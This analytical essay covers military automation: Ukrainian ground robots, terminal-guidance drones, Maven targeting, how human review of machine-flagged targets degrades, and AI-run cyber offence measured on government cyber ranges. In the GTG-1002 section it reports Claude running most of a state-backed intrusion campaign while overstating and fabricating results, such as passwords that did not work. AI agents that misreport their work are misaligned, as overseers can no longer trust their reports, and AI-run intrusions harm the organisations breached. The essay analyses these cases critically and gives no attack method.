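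It is unclear which operation Zelensky meant. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* says it could have been one by the Khartiia brigade. Bidochko dates that brigade's first fully robotised operation to late 2024, so if Zelensky meant that operation, he announced it more than a year late. A generous reading of his claim is that soldiers facing armed robots, with drones overhead, will sometimes surrender, as they might to a tank. This seems likely enough, since Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* also reports a robot unit's claim that at least two Russians had surrendered to its machines. But accepting a surrender is easier than clearing a position whose defenders keep fighting, and somebody still has to occupy the position afterwards.

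A larger attack in November 2026 went worse. The Third Army Corps sent 28 remotely controlled ground robots, some with grenade launchers, against Russian positions near Lyman, with no infantry. 24 Kanal's *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* (2026) called it the first mechanised assault by robots alone. Axe reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) that Russian drones defeated the attack. He argues that the defeat will not matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next attack might get through. He may be right, but more robots alone would not solve the problem of Russian drones, since Russia can build more of those too.

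Because the corps used robots at Lyman, failure meant losing equipment. An infantry platoon that met the same drones might have lost most of its soldiers. The corps's commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, told Reuters that robots could make commanders more open to daring operations in which many soldiers would otherwise have died. Gartzke's worry that safer fighting makes governments readier to use force applies to commanders as well.

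Assaults of this kind remain a very small part of what the robots do. By September, Ukrainian forces had carried out dozens with turreted machines, compared with more than 111,000 supply and evacuation missions that year, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* attributes this to a shortage of robots rather than reluctance to use them. Bidochko thinks that fast-changing assaults also require more resilient communications and greater autonomy. If so, buying more of the same machines would only partly solve the problem.

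### Can robots replace infantry?

Biletskyi is the most prominent optimist. Scripps News (2026) reported in April that he expected robots could soon take on up to a third of forward infantry roles. By September his corps wanted to replace around a third of its front-line troops by the end of the year, according to Reuters. He also said that infantry now perform only 10 percent of the tasks they did before the threat from the air became constant.

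A robot can take over a role without replacing a soldier. An infantryman digs, carries, watches and shoots, so a robot that takes over the carrying may do a quarter of his job while he is still needed for the rest. Some of the lost 90 percent of tasks may also have been abandoned because drones made them too dangerous, rather than taken over by machines.

Kirichenko argues that robots cannot replace infantry, because when small groups of Russians slip through the line into a town, soldiers have to clear the buildings and hold the ground afterwards. He cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who accepts that robots already take people off the front line and reduce casualties but says current technology cannot replace humans at scale. Even the deputy commander of Biletskyi's robot unit, NC13, told Reuters that the machines struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building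 or trench the way an infantry team can.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about the machines Ukraine has now. But their objection does not rule out Biletskyi's target, because a corps could remove a third of its forward soldiers and keep the rest for clearing buildings. Kirichenko himself later wrote that infantrymen are not disappearing, but that on more of the front they are less likely to be the first to attack. That fits the evidence better than either full replacement or no change. An average brigade may not be able to match Biletskyi's target, which comes from an unusually enthusiastic corps, the same one behind the 45-day robot and the Lyman assault.

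### Where the people went

No available figure shows that Ukraine's total need for soldiers has fallen. The best-known figure is for casualties, and sources disagree about whether it is a forecast or a result. Bidochko writes that the Ukrainian General Staff estimated from a 2024 model that systematic use of robots could cut losses in supported units by up to 30 percent. The Modern War Institute writes that the General Staff reports robots have cut casualties by up to 30 percent. A forecast is much weaker evidence than a measured result, and 30 percent is the maximum in both accounts.

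Lower casualties would save manpower, because an army that loses fewer soldiers needs fewer recruits to stay the same size. How much labour a ground robot saves directly depends on what it replaces. Moving 250 kilograms on foot takes ten soldiers carrying 25 kilograms each, so a robot with one operator saves a lot of labour even if it also needs a mechanic and a loader. A pickup truck needs only one driver, so replacing it with a robot saves no labour and makes the trip slower, but no driver is in the vehicle if an FPV drone hits it.

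Some infantry have moved to other work. Most members of NC13 are former infantrymen who now steer robots from a command centre, and the corps runs a workshop where mechanics prepare the vehicles. By mid-2026 the defence ministry had certified seven private schools for robot operators, and it calls trained operators a systemic need. Lazar's Group, a National Guard drone unit, has about 1,700 people, according to Military Times. These examples suggest a new support workforce, but nobody has published a count comparing it with the infantry it replaced.

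Ukraine's shortage of soldiers makes it hard to see whether robots reduce the number an army needs. A fully staffed army that saved labour might employ fewer soldiers. An army that lacks 300,000 people will send every soldier it frees to another gap, so its headcount can stay the same even as each kilometre of front needs fewer people. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that robots can keep an understaffed army fighting, but it is a poor guide to how small an army could become by choice.

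Most of Ukraine's robotised force is remotely operated, the second of the six stages from crewed equipment to automated supply and production. The chief executive of Ark Robotics, which makes such systems, estimates that no more than 1 percent of the technology used in combat is truly autonomous. There is limited evidence of one person handling several machines. Military Times describes a drone pilot who switches between three video feeds, but he attacks with only one drone at a time, steering it into a trench while the other two circle and wait.

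The third stage, automated tasks, has only begun on the ground. According to UA.News, soldiers of the National Guard's Lava regiment said in November 2026 that a robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres in combat conditions without an operator steering it. They had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot used cameras and sensors to follow the road and detect obstacles. The soldiers said this lets operators pay less attention to driving and more to mines and drone ambushes. It would also help when the satellite link fails. Each robot still has an operator, so the automation makes the work easier but has not yet reduced the crew.

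## Autonomous weapons and automated targeting

Most Ukrainian attack drones still have one pilot each, but on a growing number of them software takes over for the last few hundred metres. In headquarters, other software searches images for targets and suggests which weapon to use. Together these systems automate much of the process between detecting a target and destroying it, though neither is a fully autonomous weapon.

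### Seven steps of an attack

An attack requires a person or machine to sense an area, detect an object, classify it, track it, select it as the target, approach it and strike it. Armies have automated these steps out of order. On many drones, software handles the approach while the pilot still searches for targets.

Cameras, radars and microphones collect more data than people can monitor. Detection picks out part of an image that may matter, and classification identifies it as a tank, a tractor or a bush. Software can now do both on board a small drone. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the range of recognition software had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. ZIR, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, can label infantry,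 civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, and lock on to a target from a kilometre away. The operator still has to judge whether the label is right, partly because both armies use inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a drone module that costs $50 to $100. The pilot finds a target in the video, such as a truck, and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. VGI-9, another widely used system, lets a pilot who still has a link to the drone nudge it towards a weak spot in the armour. CSIS found that without this help the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily where it does the most damage.

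Officially, people still select the targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that a human still decides on each strike. The ministry's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a drone that automates 95 percent of the interception of Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The operator picks the Shahed and orders the attack, and the interceptor does the rest. Because the remaining 5 percent includes the decision to attack, the figure measures how much labour is automated, not how much control people have given up.

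By contrast, an expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) sees AI selecting and recognising targets in practically every published long-range strike on Russian supply vehicles, where the operator is too far away or too slow to control the end of the flight. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as selection, because an operator can choose a road and leave the software to choose the truck. Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon under the American directive depends on whether "trucks on this road" counts as a specific group of targets that the operator selected.

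*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports a clearer case, in which a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that a human had drawn.

Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone flies parts of its route alone, while a person mostly handles the final approach, which is the reverse of the usual division of work. Its target is sometimes more than 1,250 kilometres away. One operator told CSIS that for each mission, analysts he does not know send him a plan of 15 to 20 pages with minute-by-minute instructions. Automating the final approach would leave nearly all of the analysts' work in place.

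### Jamming and the last 500 metres

A jammer blocks the link between a pilot and a remotely steered drone with radio noise. If that happens near the target, the drone will probably miss unless it can complete the attack on its own.

Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. Operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, according to a Ukrainian deputy minister cited by Janes, so the pilot can lock on from outside the jammed zone and let the drone cross it. At 60 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 300 metres in 18 seconds. A pilot without a video feed would struggle to hit a moving truck after that long, but software only has to track the truck for those 18 seconds. In an early combat video described in Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge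 in Ukraine*, the drone locks on, loses its link and still hits the target.

Final guidance helps even when nobody is jamming, because a drone can lose its signal when it dives behind a hill or a building. The pilot's link can also lag by two or three seconds. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where the truck used to be.

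The pilot's link to the drone still has to last until the drone can lock on, as Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker PG Robotics, points out in Channel 24's *Останні 500 метрів війни*. He says that the better jammers protect a target, the better the connection a pilot needs just to see it. If the jammed zone extends beyond the distance at which a pilot can recognise a tank, the drone must find the tank as well as fly to it. Jamming could therefore lead an army to automate target selection, even if it only set out to automate the approach.

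The expert quoted by UNN expects a compromise in which the operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone then searches there. He warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and endanger its own side's troops or civilians.

Armies can also avoid jamming by steering drones through a fibre-optic cable. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's are cable-guided, though these figures are hard to check. A cable keeps a person in control until impact, but each drone needs its own pilot. An army short of pilots therefore has a reason to prefer autonomy even where cable works.

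The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the Tyuvik, a Russian light attack drone whose makers announced serial production in May 2025. The makers say it strikes on its own after an operator has chosen the target.

### How much more often guided drones hit

CSIS estimates that ordinary drone strikes succeed about 10 to 20 percent of the time, and strikes by drones with autonomous navigation about 70 to 80 percent. These are informed estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, because the study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, including some that make the equipment.

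The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is 1.4 to 2.7 times what a highly skilled pilot achieves, but might be seven times what a beginner does. Units may also save their guided drones for large, clearly visible targets, which would make the drones look more effective than they are.

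Even a smaller gain would save labour. A unit needs about eight drones on average to hit a target if 12 percent of them hit, but fewer than two if 75 percent do. CSIS gives similar figures, with one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine. Each drone still has its own pilot, but the unit gets the same result from about a sixth of the flights.

Automatic modes also shorten training. Soldiers can learn to use them in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. For a government worried about depending on particular people, shorter training may matter more than the hit rate, because a pilot with a rare skill is much harder to replace than one with a day's training.

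The best newer evidence is a test that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, held in 2026. Seven companies each had up to three attempts. A drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies achieved the two hits needed to pass.

A module that hits with chance *p* on each attempt has a 3*p*² − 2*p*³ chance of hitting at least twice in three attempts. That is about 6 percent for a module that hits 15 percent of the time, 50 percent for one that hits half the time, and 84 percent for one that hits three quarters of the time. Six passes out of seven would therefore be very unlikely if the modules hit only as often as an ordinary pilot, but the result is consistent with both the range CSIS reported and a rate of 90 percent. The ministry's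 description of the scenario includes no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic, so the test mostly measured tracking and flying.

Results were more mixed in a trial that included jamming. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* that drones from eight manufacturers engaged targets at up to 25 kilometres under electronic attack, but only some of the designs completed the full programme.

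Ukraine's use of AI in drones has grown. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates large-scale use of AI on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. The ministry says successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since January 2026, but this is a count of hits, which could rise simply because units fly more guided drones. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones.

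Some forecasts of the gains from AI guidance are higher than the arithmetic supports. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analyst's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and suggested that this would easily mean a twelvefold increase in killing power. If half of a fleet becomes three or four times as likely to hit, a fleet of the same size gets only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. The rest of the twelvefold increase would have to come from buying more drones.

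### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Final guidance starts after somebody has chosen a target. Selecting targets is harder to automate, because most things near a battlefield are not targets.

Suppose a drone searches a district containing 1,000 objects, such as cars, tractors, sheds and wrecks, and ten of them are enemy vehicles. Its detector finds 95 percent of real targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. On average, it flags 9.5 of the ten targets and 19.8 of the other 990 objects, so about one in three flagged objects is a target. If the drone attacked everything it flagged, it would hit about twice as many wrong objects as right ones.

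Targets are so rare that even a working detector, which mistakes only a small share of non-targets for targets, raises more false alarms than correct ones. The table shows how this changes under different conditions or checks.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets in 1,000 objects | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 target in 1,000 | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |
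| 500 targets in 1,000 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 10 targets, false-alarm rate up to 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10 targets, plus an independent second check of equal quality | 9.0 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 10 targets, plus a second check that always repeats half the first one's false alarms | 9.0 | 10.1 | 47% |

A second check helps most when it uses different evidence from the first, such as heat instead of shape or a view from another angle, because two programs trained on the same pictures may well mistake the same tractor for a gun. Each added check also wrongly rejects a few real targets, so a commander who fears missing one has a reason to skip it.

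Choosing where to search can help as much as checking the alarms. A pilot who steers to a known trench line before releasing control, or an officer who draws a box on a map, raises the proportion of real targets among the objects the software examines. The hand-drawn map behind the Swedish strike matters for this reason. But the machine's accuracy then depends on the map, which can become outdated within days if villagers return to an area that had held only soldiers.

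Error rates also change with conditions. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, notes that a system that recognises a tank on a sunny day may fail in fog or snow, or when a tree hides part of the vehicle. More varied training images should help. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine. These models may still do worse in a jungle or a foreign city, where the fields, roofs and cars look different.

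### One person, many weapons

In exercises, single operators have directed groups of 20 drones and of more than 100 robots. Combat use is far behind. CSIS found in March 2025 that swarming in Ukraine was limited to small-scale experiments, with no fully developed swarm whose drones communicate, decide and adapt together. *Automating the Kill Chain* (2026), an essay in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, predicts that one pilot will in time manage three drones, then ten, then a hundred.

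The essay also describes a demonstration by the American company Scout AI. A commander gave an order in ordinary language to find and destroy a vehicle, and software divided the work between ground robots and drones. According to the essay, it will be a long time before the system is much more than a sales video. That assessment seems fair, since the demonstration was a staged task with one target.

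Automating the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight barely reduces the number of pilots needed. A ten-kilometre flight at 60 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes. If software flies the last 500 metres, it frees the pilot for 30 seconds, or 5 percent of the flight. This automation is enough to improve the hit rate, but it does not give the pilot enough time to look after a second drone.

If software also handled take-off and the journey, a drone would need a person for only one minute, to find and confirm the target. One operator could then in principle run ten drones, provided they arrived a minute apart. If all ten arrived together, nine would have to circle over defended ground while their batteries ran down. The Fourth Law, a company that already sells final guidance, has published a plan for this wider automation, which adds automatic bombing, target recognition, navigation without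 satellites, and take-off and landing.

Jamming by their own side also limits drones. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time of the CSIS study said it frequently disrupted them.

The need to confirm targets will be the hardest limit to remove on how many weapons one operator can direct, because it is deliberate. An operator who must approve each target can direct only as many weapons as he has time to assess targets for. To direct more, he must approve something broader, such as attacks on every armoured vehicle in a given area until noon. Giving each operator more machines therefore tends to make human decisions less precise, even though a person still gives the order.

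### Maven and the targeting staff

Finding targets also takes a great deal of desk work, and the best-known system for automating that work is the American Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) traces it to a Pentagon project founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor.

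Maven brings drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on to one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition programs search the pictures and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can check the label and select the target, and the system then lists available aircraft or missiles, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the attack and watches the result.

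Before Maven, people did much of this by carrying information between separate systems, including on printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), all US combatant commands now use Maven, and it is spreading into support work in logistics, readiness and budgeting.

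*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reports that the corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people, using Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* and CSIS repeat the comparison from Probasco without confirming it separately.

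Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, officials and contractors without attributing their remarks, and watched one exercise. The brief does not explain how anyone measured equal performance, and it compares an exercise with a war. The count of 20 people also leaves out engineers outside the cell, at the software companies, at least 21 of them, that helped develop the system. Even Cukor's rough figures imply a smaller saving. If analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and software removed all of that work, one analyst could do the work of 33, not 100.

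The comparison is therefore good evidence that a targeting cell can be much smaller, but it does little to show that an army can cut its intelligence staff by 99 percent. Griselda, a Ukrainian program, transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian conversations, and its founder told CSIS that it reduces the human labour by an estimated 99 percent. He sells the program and so has an interest in a high estimate, but a large saving is believable for transcription.

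The clearest evidence from combat concerns speed. CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Planners may have listed many of those targets before the war, so the software did not necessarily find a thousand new ones in a day. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* gives a still higher capacity, taken from Katrina Manson's book on Maven. CSIS cites the same book for a tenfold gain from image recognition and a further fivefold gain from language models. Together these gains make the same fiftyfold increase, so the two sources are probably repeating one claim.

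There is less public evidence on accuracy. In reported tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Those tests are a few years old, and the software has since improved. Soldiers told Probasco that changing weather had made one algorithm worse and that developers quickly improved it. The developers could do this because experienced people noticed the problem, and a targeting cell that has cut most of its analysts may have fewer people who can spot such problems. For the Iran campaign, CSIS gives the number of targets struck but not the number wrongly identified.

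Maven has also made the Pentagon depend on an AI supplier. Its language-model features have run on Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said this would not happen again. A headquarters that replaces analysts with software may come to depend on a supplier that can also refuse, at least until it has a second one.

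### How review becomes a formality

Officials answer most worries about these systems by pointing to the person who approves each strike. The value of that approval depends on what the person can see and how long they have to review it.

Probasco reports that army leaders want Maven to help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did that work, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds without a break. If two people had to check each target, each person would have 36 seconds per target. That may be plenty of time to assess a tank in an open field, but it is very little to work out who else is in a house with the target.

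The most detailed public account of hurried human review of targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked Gaza residents as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was male. The magazine reported that the officers knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, human approval of every strike caught few of the program's mistakes.

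Even with enough time to review each target, analysts may defer to the software, because people tend to accept advice from a machine that is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. After the software has marked 200 targets correctly, an analyst has little reason to study the next one. He often sees only the evidence the software has selected, so he cannot check its conclusion independently. Rejecting a target also takes more effort than approving one, because he may have to explain the rejection to a commander, whereas he can defend a mistaken approval by pointing to the software's recommendation.

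CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. That could be true where the software saves analysts hours of collecting data, leaving them more time to think. But a commander can use the saved hours to strike more targets instead, and the number of targets is what gets reported. At the 18th Airborne Corps, General Michael Kurilla judged the programme's progress by targeting efficiency. This made sense for developing software quickly, but it gives no one a reason to take more time over decisions.

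An army can test whether its reviewers are checking the software's alarms or simply approving them. In the example with 1,000 objects, about 20 of the 29 alarms are false, so a careful reviewer should reject roughly two thirds of them. A reviewer who rejects only two is approving whatever the software flags. Commanders could record rejection rates and the time spent on each decision, and add known false targets to the queue, much as airport security managers send fake weapons through the scanners. Some reviewers should also see the raw picture before they see the software's label. These checks take staff time, so they reduce the time the software saves.

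## Cyber offence carried out by AI

Cyber offence may need fewer people than any other military work once software can do it well. Hackers already do nearly all their work on computers, so automating it doesn't require building robots, as automating the work of mechanics or scouts would. A program that can replace one hacker can be copied thousands of times in a day if there are enough computers to run it, while training thousands of people takes years. It also needs few support staff, because the computers sit far from the front in a data centre that other people already maintain.

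*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect fast progress in cyber offence. It argues that abundant AI labour will speed up fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. An attacker can often obtain the software a target uses and practise on a private copy. This is harder with equipment that isn't sold, such as the control system of a foreign warship.

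Cyber weapons also lose their usefulness in ways that tanks do not. An attacker can no longer exploit a flaw once the defender repairs it, and a thousand copies of one program may attack so similarly that defenders who learn to recognise one can recognise them all.

A cyber operation has four broad phases. Attackers find targets, get into a network, move through it to the machines they want, and produce an effect, such as stealing files or shutting down a service.

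### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of AI doing most of this work in a real operation. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude model to try to break into about 30 technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and described it as sponsored by the Chinese state.

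| Phase | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Surveyed the networks | Chose the organisations |
| Gaining entry | Found weaknesses and prepared the attack | Approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected and tested passwords and other credentials | Authorised their use, especially on sensitive systems |
| Producing an effect | Sorted stolen data by its intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |

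Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one person doing only review could run roughly 18 to 30 such tasks at once, far more than the number of drones one Ukrainian pilot can fly.

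That figure makes the system look more autonomous than it was, because people also had to build the framework that connected Claude to its tools and check what it reported. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The group also seems to have handed some of the networks it had entered to other teams for longer-term spying, and the 10 to 20 percent does not include those teams' work.

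Security researchers criticised the report when it came out. It contains no technical indicators, such as server addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could use to check the story, and it does not explain how Anthropic traced the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The company also has a commercial interest in the story, since it presents the episode as a reason for defenders to use Claude.

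The figure of 80 to 90 percent calls for the most caution. Anthropic inferred it from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. But ordinary scanning programs, which hackers have used for decades, also perform thousands of actions after one command, and the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools of this kind. A high share of the activity therefore need not mean an equally high share of the labour. The report is good evidence that an AI system can link the phases of an operation with people approving the main steps, but poor evidence of how many hackers the group would otherwise have needed.

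### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests can measure what AI systems do without help, which is hard to establish from a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, runs many of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack practice. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

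AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May a newer version had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better by chance almost one time in five. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never finished, and this is better evidence of improvement.

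| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
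| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI measures the speed of progress on a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could manage was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of almost 6.

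Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. If the length of task that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, it would reach eight hours in the summer of 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was already completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison rests on only six tasks, and it may exaggerate the improvement because Sonnet 4.5 was possibly not the best model of its day. AISI would not say whether the two models marked a new trend or a one-off jump, because its tests were no longer hard enough to tell.

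AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with a security company and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers did not build in a route through the defences, so a model had to find one. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

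Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened cyber range in every run they completed. The newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but a state does not need every attempt to work. At $168 each, a thousand attempts would cost roughly as much as employing one well-paid specialist for a year.

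### What a simulated network leaves out

The ranges AISI used in the spring had no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but still had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert and shut the intruder out. That matters because the median attack lasts 15 hours, which would give a competent team two shifts to notice it.

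Help Net Security lists other ways the test favoured the attacker. One important Windows protection was switched off, the software lacked recent security updates, and the network was small. A mistake in the range's setup also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work to reach. The models still had no passwords, but Mathur rightly distinguishes breaking into a network from starting inside it in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The next version of the range will test the two separately.

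Some differences make real networks easier to attack than the simulated one, such as forgotten servers and employees who open the wrong attachment. The NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because larger budgets or a human guide could improve it.

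The NCSC thinks the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks by themselves, but it sees no evidence that they could evade a capable security team. That seems about right. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI-testing company Irregular, describes a different kind of test, against current commercial software and hardware. Astra did much better than its predecessor on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top category, "Elite". Government and military networks are likely to contain more Elite-level problems than an ordinary company's.

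### Automated attacks outside the laboratory

By the second half of 2026, attackers were using AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) against live networks. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that turns an operator's instructions into tasks for several agents. Criminals and state-aligned hackers had used it since at least August (Anews, *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide*, 2026). In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said the program let people with little technical skill run complex operations.

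The confirmed damage is smaller than some headlines imply. One campaign stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The figure of more than 2,250 organisations for another campaign counts attempts to sign in, not successful breaches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems but could not verify the successes they claimed elsewhere. Such claims need checking, since Claude fabricated some in the GTG-1002 campaign.

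The clearest sign that AI saves labour would be one small team breaching many targets at once. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* repeats a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. If accurate, that is far more than the handful of successes in GTG-1002, but the claim does not include how many people were involved or how valuable the targets were.

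### Who works in a cyber force

States have never needed many people for cyber offence. US Cyber Command, which runs American military operations in cyberspace, announced in 2018 that its main operational force had reached full strength, with 133 teams and about 6,200 people. It has since planned more teams. Britain's National Cyber Force, which the armed forces and intelligence agencies run together, began in 2020 with a reported target of about 3,000 people within ten years. Both figures predate the AI systems described here, so they reflect the staff needed when people did the work.

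The American force equals about half a percent of the country's 1.3 million active-duty troops, so replacing every member with software would barely reduce military headcount. A drone fleet can replace large numbers of infantry, but automated cyber offence replaces a small group of specialists who are expensive, hard to recruit and able to earn more elsewhere. Automation would probably have a larger effect on output, since the same few thousand people could attack many more networks. A state that never had such specialists might also acquire a capable force without recruiting any.

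Much of the remaining work is defensive. Of the American force's 133 teams, 68 protected the military's own networks. The Pentagon has estimated its wider cyber workforce at about 225,000 people, including civilians and contractors, and most of them build, run and protect systems. AI can help them too, but every robot and automated headquarters adds another system for somebody to defend.

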